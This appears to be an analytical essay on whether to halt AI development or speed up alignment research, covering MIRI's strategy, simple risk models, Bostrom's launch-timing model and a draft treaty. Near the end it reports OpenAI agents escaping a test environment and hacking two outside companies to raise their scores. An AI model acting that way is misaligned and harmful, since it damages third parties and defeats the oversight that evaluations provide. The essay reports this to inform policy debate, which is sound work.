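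The other premise is that alignment research is too slow. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but thought alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. It doubted that a well-funded crash program would help, because the program would need leaders who could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one and who would reject every proposal if none was sound. MIRI thought too few people could do this, and that researchers had strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. Its research leaders put the risk of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

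MIRI concludes that governments should stop development first and let researchers solve alignment afterwards. This conclusion needs the further premise that people are more likely to achieve a halt than to speed up alignment research enough, which MIRI didn't believe for most of its history.

### How MIRI came to campaign for a ban

Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within about three years Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment. According to MIRI's history, it concentrated on mathematical foundations from 2013 and began trying research closer to engineering in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer program had "largely failed".

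Until 2023, MIRI's leaders had more hope of finding a technical solution than of getting governments to agree on a halt. They changed their minds partly because they lost more of their hope in research and partly because politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a Senate forum on AI attended by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom).

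MIRI's strategy for 2024 ranked policy and communication above research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon admitted that such efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. He said in a statement to the Senate that he was hopeful a large research effort would eventually solve alignment, perhaps over generations, but thought time was running short. One colleague disagreed with the strategy, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term and that technical evidence would influence regulators and AI companies more than public campaigning.

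MIRI went further that year and stopped supporting Agent Foundations, its theoretical research program, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it, according to a discussion of the June newsletter from MIRI (2024). It still sponsored some other alignment work. MIRI wrote in its communications strategy that it wanted to "shatter" rather than shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable.

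Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including the builders. They propose the same kind of worldwide ban that Yudkowsky has called for elsewhere, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international supervision. They would also outlaw published research into more powerful AI techniques, and they accept that governments might have to destroy a data center whose owners defied the ban.

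The ban would apply to careful developers too. MIRI (2025) considered a single project under tight international control, with all other AI development banned, and still thought that by far the most likely result was that everyone would die. On this view, ending the race between companies would not be enough, because even a developer with no competitors wouldn't know how to align a superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI applications.

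MIRI now says "the only reasonable response" is to stop AI development altogether until researchers have solved alignment. Soares, its president, has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).

### Is alignment as hard as MIRI thinks?

SE Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), rejects the premise that alignment is extremely hard. Gyges considers AI a roughly normal science, dangerous in the same way as physics or biology but perhaps more so. Gyges quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks aligning agents like current language models is "fairly straightforward" and that standard research has a good chance of achieving it over the next ten years. Gyges adds that people can now convey their intentions and preferences to a computer, which they couldn't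 do a decade ago. Gyges also argues that an AI couldn't secretly improve itself in someone's basement, as some pessimists once feared, because training a frontier model takes far too much computing power and electricity. Only about five companies do such work, which is few enough for outsiders to watch.

These are reasons to lower the estimate, and anyone they persuade will see less need for a halt. But an AI that understands human values may not act on them. MIRI points out that an AI can answer an ethics test correctly without caring about ethics. In 2026, several companies' models broke into real systems during tests. Millidge's schedule could even support a slowdown, because if standard research needs ten years and superintelligence arrives in two, people will need either much faster research or more time.

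Gyges also thinks that campaigning for a ban makes it harder to get more useful measures, such as interpretability research (attempts to explain what happens inside neural networks), safety evaluations and rules about when companies may release a model. Another writer quoted in the essay argues that even if the risk is fairly high, a pause campaign will probably fail and make AI politics worse. Someone who puts the risk at 90% should take this objection as seriously as someone who puts it at 10%, because it concerns what the campaign would achieve.

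### The speed of research and the time available

A simple model shows how research and time work together:

*P* = *P*₀ × *e*^(−*kt*)

*P*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if developers built superintelligence today, *t* is the number of years until they build it, and *k* is the rate of safety progress. If *k* is 0.1, research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Better research raises *k*, and a halt raises *t*.

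Suppose *P*₀ is 90%, *k* is 0.1 and superintelligence is two years away. The risk will then be 74% when it arrives. Doubling either the speed of research (*k*) or the time available (*t*) would lower the risk to 60%, because the result depends only on *k* multiplied by *t*. A halt only postpones the danger if *k* is zero, because the risk is still 90% whenever superintelligence arrives. Even the fastest research can't reduce the risk if *t* is zero.

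If *P*₀ were 10% instead, the risk would be 8.2% after two years, and doubling either *k* or *t* would reduce it to 6.7%. Both measures would save fewer lives than at 90%, but they would still be equally good.

The model can also compare a political campaign with a research grant. A ten-year halt would raise *t* from 2 to 12 and cut the risk from 74% to 27%. A campaign that made this halt one percentage point more likely would reduce the risk by about 0.47 points on average. Making research 3% faster would reduce it by about the same amount. This equivalence holds whether *P*₀ is 10% or 90%, so a donor choosing between the two can compare their costs without knowing which estimate is right.

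The time left affects the comparison much more. One extra year doubles the time available for research if superintelligence is a year away, but adds only 5% if it is twenty years away. Doubling the rate of research within a year would be hard because new researchers need training. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028. He therefore advises people without technical skills, and plausibly many with them, to spend the next 6 to 12 months trying to bring about a pause or an aggressive slowdown. He still wants some researchers to work on alignment in case superintelligence comes soon anyway.

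A high estimate helps justify a halt that has large downsides, such as delaying new medicines. In the model, a ten-year halt reduces the risk by 47 points if *P*₀ is 90%, but by only 5 points if it is 10%. Someone who thinks ten years of delay would be as bad as a 10-point rise in the risk should accept the halt at 90% and reject it at 10%. Research has no comparable downside unless it speeds up AI development. So a pessimist has more reason to accept a halt with large downsides, but may still find that research achieves more for the same money.

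### Does safety research need frontier models?

The model treats the rate of research and the time available as independent, which they may not be. Some opponents of a pause argue that researchers learn most from the newest models, and that a halt would leave them studying outdated ones. If research went half as fast during the ten extra years, the halt would reduce the risk to 45% instead of 27%.

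In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) accepts part of this reasoning. His first choice is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that care most about alignment to pause together just before they reach superintelligence. They would use their lead over less careful rivals, perhaps six months, to do alignment research with very advanced AIs. On an older discussion page, Alexander suggested that how hard alignment is matters less than how well it would yield to "10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century".

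If those AIs sped research up tenfold, a six-month pause at the last moment would reduce the risk to 45%, the same as ten years at half speed. If they only doubled the speed, the pause would reduce the risk to 67%. The larger reduction depends on having AIs capable enough to solve alignment and trustworthy enough to be believed before anyone has solved alignment. MIRI considers plans of this kind unsound for that reason.

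The companies would also have to gain a lead before they could use it, and gaining it could shorten the time available. In the model, making research 50% faster does not help if it also cuts the time until superintelligence by a third, for example from 24 months to 16. The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, complains that Alexander's backup plan amounts in practice to telling the good companies to accelerate. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that he repeatedly put a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on a pause.

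A company could also pause on its own without giving up research. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop training more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products. It could resume training if other companies didn't follow. If this raised *k* from 0.1 to 0.13 and *t* from 2 years to 2.5, the risk would fall from 74% to 65%. Raising only one of them would lower it to about 70%. The increase in *t* is an assumption, since *t* might barely change if rivals kept going.

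### Why the estimate is high

Imagine three people who each expect superintelligence in two years and put the risk of catastrophe at 90%, allowing for the safety work already under way. The first thinks *k* is only 0.01 because alignment is a hard problem, and that a huge research program would raise it to 0.011. The second agrees that *k* is now 0.01 but blames neglect, and thinks the same program would raise it to 0.3.

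The third blames a lack of coordination. He thinks there is an 80% chance that some developer will ignore every precaution and cause a catastrophe, and a 50% risk of catastrophe if that doesn't happen. He thinks the research program would halve the 50% risk. An enforced ten-year halt would reduce the 80% risk to 20%, because the inspectors who enforced it could later check that everyone used the available safety methods. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the reasons for a high estimate can matter.

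| Why the risk is 90% | Risk with a research program | Risk with a ten-year halt | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 89.8% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| Alignment is neglected | 50.4% | 81.4% | 2.5% |
| Developers are uncoordinated | 85.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

If alignment is hard, the halt is better than the research program, but ten years of it would still reduce the risk only slightly. At that rate, researchers would need about 220 extra years to bring the risk down to 10%. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use a halt to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to more capable successors. If those successors raised *k* to 0.1, they could achieve the same reduction in about 22 years.

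Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, bases his pessimism more on neglect and carelessness. In March 2026 he wrote that he couldn't see how the risk of extinction could be below 25% on the current path. He found little resemblance between the response to AI and the Apollo program, whose engineers worked out minute details and planned for remote possibilities. He noted that investment in AI capabilities is more than 100 times investment in safety, and that companies plan to have AI solve alignment by methods that don't yet exist. He also thought that people with the most serious doubts about alignment rarely get powerful jobs at AI companies.

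Dickens could imagine the risk being below 25% if companies still raced but took the difficulties seriously and funded enough safety work. This gives some support to the view that research could solve much of the problem. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, described by Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 72% wanted safety research to have more priority, and more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

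But neglect is easier to fix in some fields than in others. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks climate activists did well at attracting funding for renewable energy. He expects alignment research to be much harder to accelerate than renewable energy, because it is less clear how to measure progress and money is less of a bottleneck. MIRI has similar doubts about a crash program. If Ngo and MIRI are right, a hundredfold increase in spending could raise *k* by much less than a hundredfold.

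Employees of AI companies often emphasize coordination. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down together. Research can't remove that pressure, but it could make an agreement easier to enforce by giving inspectors better tests.

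Most pessimists are unsure which explanation is right. Seth Herd, in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, argues that if alignment is very hard, people must stop AI development or probably die, and that if it is easier, they should mainly work on alignment. Intelligent people who have studied the problem disagree sharply about how hard it is, so he recommends both slowing development and working hard on alignment. He worries that the two camps will otherwise cancel each other out in public, with one insisting that alignment is nearly impossible and the other that it isn't.

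### Pessimists who choose research, and others who want a halt

A person who puts the risk at 90% should prefer alignment research if a halt seems unachievable. Before 2023, MIRI's staff were already very pessimistic but saw little hope of a halt. When MIRI changed its strategy, it thought the situation was only a little less bleak than the year before. Its opinion of which plan was more likely to work had changed more.

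Some people still share MIRI's earlier view. One commenter in an online discussion expects the public to panic about AI, but expects no pause once governments and militaries understand how powerful it is. The commenter would rather persuade more people to work frantically on the hardest parts of alignment. Personal skills also matter, since a gifted mathematician with no talent for politics may do more good through research even if a halt is the better goal for society.

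Some people with lower estimates also support prohibitions. Brennan, whose estimate is only about 1%, would outlaw the deployment of unverified AI. In October 2025, Hinton, whose adjusted estimate is 10–20%, signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. A person with a low estimate could support such a ban because it seems that little would be lost by waiting, or because research probably needs only a little more time.

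Another reason to halt development is moral. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. This rule would apply at a 10% risk as well as at 90%.

People with similar estimates can also reach opposite conclusions. Amodei has put a 25% chance on things going really, really badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but he opposes a pause. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

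Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reportedly puts the risk at about one in three. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and expects a safe slowdown to take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown will probably need China's agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

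## How long should development wait at each level of risk?

People who want to halt AI development until it is safer have to decide how much risk they would accept. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but about 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the best time to launch it for people alive today. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait in his model is zero when the risk starts at 10% and about 15 years when it starts at 95%. The waits are much longer if future generations count too.

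### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease will probably die within months without an operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient may live many more healthy years. The patient could also wait for a more skillful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because everyone now alive will die within decades without superintelligence, which might cure diseases and reverse aging.

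His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there. This is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

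(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below 97%. The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for people's health. If it added only 20 years to the average life, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33%.

Bostrom's *x* covers human extinction only. It leaves out catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose control of the future.

In the discussion under the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on the basis of this model would be highly misleading. The model shows only the effect on average life expectancy. It leaves out who gains and who loses, and it counts the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the fortieth. Few people would accept a coin flip between immediate death and double their remaining years plus one, even though it would raise their life expectancy.

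One reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would favor killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find this horrifying, and considered a 97% chance of killing everyone even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that killing 97% of people for the benefit of the other 3% would treat people very unequally, which some would count against it.

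### A rule for when to stop waiting

Bostrom's second model allows for a delay, during which the risk falls at a continuous rate *k*, as in the earlier comparison of research with a halt. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105. Meanwhile, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year.

The best time to launch is when a little more waiting would do as much harm as good. Suppose the risk has fallen to *p*. Waiting reduces it at a rate of *kp* a year, and a successful launch is worth 1,400 years of life, so the gain from greater safety is 1,400*kp* years for each year of waiting. People also get to live through the year itself, which adds 1. On the other side, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during the year and missing a launch worth 1,400 × (1 − *p*) years on average. That costs 35 × (1 − *p*) years. The two sides are equal when

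1,400*kp* + 1 = 35(1 − *p*)

which gives

*p* = 34 / (35 + 1,400*k*)

The level of risk at which to launch depends on how fast safety improves, not on the starting risk. People who start at 50% and people who start at 95% should launch at the same level of risk, but the second group will take longer to reach it.

| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
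|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Without safety progress, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is 95%, but never to launch if it is 99%, because that risk is above the threshold and will stay there. The web version gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% with 1% progress. This seems to be a copying error, since 14.3 years is the correct figure for the neighboring cell, where the starting risk is 80%. A reader who recoded the model also got about 31 years for the 95% case.

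Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, so a long wait is unnecessary, and if research is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 90% and thinks research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year should wait 26 years and then go ahead despite a 69% chance of extinction.

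The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate is 2.5% a year from the start, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% a year in a population of 8 billion. Most people now alive are not yet old, so most of their deaths are decades away. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the threshold with 10% progress would be about 6% instead of 19%, and the wait from a risk of 20% would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The right answer is somewhere in between, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

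### Impatience, caution and age

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3%, so each year of life counts 3% less than the year before. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, compared with 35 times without discounting. If safety isn't improving, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%, so at a risk of 50% or more, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching.

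Discounting matters much less if research removes 10% of the risk each year. In that case, discounting lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years when the risk is 50%, and from 15.5 to 17.4 years when it is 95%.

Bostrom also considers a case where life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. With the same discount rate, this shortens the wait to 6.7 years if the risk starts at 50%. When he allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, which he estimates from studies in health economics, the wait rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%. Even if life after launch would be infinitely good, people who care only about their own futures should wait if the risk is too high, because waiting improves their chance of reaching that life. With 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, they should wait until the risk is down to 34%.

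The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. Without discounting, and if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should favor launching once the risk is down to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait until it is 13%. If both started from the same high estimate, the younger person would want to wait about 12 years longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favor an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

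### Pausing at the last moment

The calculations so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom expects progress to jump once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers could then test that system and use it in their research. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. After the system arrives, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, before slowing down again.

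On these assumptions, the five years before the system arrives cut the risk by only 23%, while the 1.3 years after it arrives cut the risk by almost half. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 20%. If developers could have the system today, the best choice in the model would be to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years from now, even though the risk at launch would then be 26%. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this strategy of building the system quickly and then pausing before launch.

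The recommendation to hurry depends on that burst of progress, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured. It also depends on developers pausing before launch. If they hurried and competition then prevented the pause, they would launch with the full 50% risk.

Tests could help people decide when to end a pause. Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and that researchers test it each time they remove another 20% of the risk. A system with a 20% chance of causing extinction fails a test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after the system arrives and reduces the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because people no longer wait so long for systems that keep passing. A rule based on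 test results is therefore better than a fixed date, provided the people in charge are willing to obey it after a failure.

### Counting future generations

For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, the deaths of individuals are a weaker reason to hurry, because new people are born. The main danger in waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the risk from superintelligence.

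Let *b* be the annual probability that something other than AI causes extinction. Waiting lowers the risk from AI by *kp* a year, but it also puts at stake the 1 − *p* chance that a launch would have gone well, at a cost of *b*(1 − *p*). These are equal when

*p* = *b* / (*b* + *k*)

The rule closely resembles Bostrom's, but it uses a small risk of extinction instead of everyone's much larger risk of dying. If *b* is 0.1% and research removes 10% of the AI risk each year, the threshold is 0.9%. The last column of the table uses these figures, though the value of *b* is only an illustration.

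| Risk today | Wait for people now alive | The same with a 3% discount rate | Wait that gives humanity the best chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 38 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 44 years |

Someone who wants to maximize humanity's chance of survival should wait longer at a 10% risk than someone who counts only people now alive should wait at a 95% risk. So people who disagree about how long to wait may agree about the danger and differ only about whose interests count.

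The wait would still end eventually, and sooner if the world were more dangerous in other ways. If *b* were 1%, the threshold would be nearly 9%, and the wait from a risk of 50% would be about 17 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noticed that selfish developers should accept higher risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques might not always make people safer. For example, a developer who would have waited at a risk of 40% might launch if a technique cut the risk to 15%.

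*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by Charles Jones, models how long a planner should keep using AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer, the planner should stop early. If AI also helps people live longer, the planner should accept much more risk, which is why a model built around 1,400-year lives favors haste. An extension by Houlden allows the economy to grow without AI, so a pause sacrifices less growth, and allows safety to improve during a pause, which makes pausing more useful.

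Even modest concern for future generations is enough to change how long people should wait. The reader who recoded Bostrom's model calculated how long people could wait if they gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best selfish choice is to wait 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Someone who accepted 1,008 years could wait 11 years, and the risk would then be about 6% instead of 19%. The same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years in every case the reader tried.

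### Objections and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, known for the argument from astronomical stakes, now leaves future generations out of his analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that Bostrom is open about the omission, but thinks this openness lets him disown reckless conclusions while still publishing them. In the online discussion, one reader called the paper's moral view sociopathic and said that earlier generations who followed it would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

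Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this view as a complete account of what matters, but considers it one part of a more plausible mixture of views. He thinks it useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. He also said that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever live. Another reader supported him, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. This is some evidence that most people care less about distant descendants than about themselves. But they might still be willing to give up a tenth of a thousand-year life to prevent extinction, and that willingness would be enough to justify a much longer wait.

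Even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children and grandchildren favors waiting, but concern for aging parents favors hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply covers only relatives who already exist. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not written.

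Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be somewhat excessive, since it would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The omission seriously weakens the comparison with surgery, because a heart patient decides whether to accept the risk, while the launch of superintelligence would impose it on everyone, including those who had refused. Bostrom told Kulveit that people can analyze the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but it means his calculation can't show that a company has the right to go ahead.

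Readers also questioned the 1,400-year lifespan. One thought it arbitrary and suspected that a million or a billion years would have made launching at once the best choice in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary. But a larger number would change little in the timing model. With 10% progress, even an infinite lifespan would raise the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because a longer lifespan also increases what people lose if the launch fails.

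A smaller gain in life expectancy would matter much more. One reader suggested that only billionaires might get the treatments, in which case average life expectancy would hardly rise. If everyone's life expectancy rose from 40 years to only 60, the threshold with 10% progress would be about 6%. The wait would then be 11 years if the risk started at 20% and nearly 20 years if it started at 50%.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, so fewer people would die during a pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, which starts with a 95% risk, the best pause grows from 6.3 years to 24.7 if ordinary death rates fall to the level he expects after a successful launch. He admits that such a breakthrough could change the answer considerably, but a reader complained that he never estimates how likely it is. Others proposed freezing people's bodies or brains when they die, in the hope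 of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks existing methods have a decent chance of preserving people well enough, but he notes that almost nobody uses them. He considers longevity medicine easier to spread, though progress has been slow.

Several critics worried most about how people would use the paper. Häggström wrote that the thought of policymakers reading it gave him nightmares, and he feared it would encourage Amodei to race faster. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the harbor slogan as reasons to accelerate, and to ignore the assumptions behind them. Bostrom called this plausible and said that staying on message was not his strength.

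Bostrom warns that his models don't support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. Pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again when it would help more. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance dangerously fast afterward. He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, far shorter than the 9.4-year wait his rule gives for a 50% risk.

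## How tractable are a halt and alignment research on current evidence?

A halt or a research program is tractable if a realistic amount of effort would lower the risk. MIRI's researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could enforce a worldwide halt, but there is little sign that governments want one. Alignment research doesn't require a treaty, and in 2026 its tests led OpenAI to withhold a model. But nobody has shown that its methods would work on an AI much more capable than today's, and companies are using AI to build more capable AI faster.

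### What a halt would require

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They would be the first members of the council running the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. The coalition would give signatories access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on countries that refused to sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

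The draft would limit how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, anyone may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and anything between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly half its top speed, they would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper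 one in two years. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the rules, but not on a dangerous scale unless training methods improved.

The draft also bans some research because training methods keep improving. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen each year to a third of the previous year's level. If that continued for five years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP achieves now, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think officials could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work.

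Restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, since researchers can work on an idea without a data center. A later MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is devoted to this problem. It suggests also banning research that would undermine the inspections, such as work on training one model across many scattered computers, but doesn't specify exactly which research should be illegal.

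The coalition would start by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside it. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members could move on to diplomacy, economic sanctions and finally other ways of disrupting the project. The halt would end once conditions were safe enough, which could take decades. The suggested conditions include an alignment field with a record of solving problems for years and broad agreement that its methods work. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

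They believed in late 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that enforcement would get harder as chips spread and AI developers needed less computing power. Because they saw no political will for the full agreement, they proposed reaching it in stages, beginning with measures to build trust and share information.

### Who wants to slow down?

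Much of the recent pressure comes from inside the industry. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures a day after publication, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. OpenAI also supported the letter, saying in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

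In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause but now proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. He also wants limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and on the overall pace of development. Under one of these limits, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors.

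Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of this rule, with a wait of 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends, though he says the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and says no incident prompted the delay. The short wait suggests that a company will do little alone when its rivals can carry on, even if its chief executive thinks more is necessary.

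OpenAI has briefly paused work after accidents. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their scores. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These episodes show that a leading company can stop quickly without collapsing. However, OpenAI stopped for days to repair its own security, while the halt MIRI wants would last for years and cover every developer.

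The strongest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason.

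Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. But the president, whose administration prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance to pass modest rules instead of heavy ones. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that regulation might take a while.

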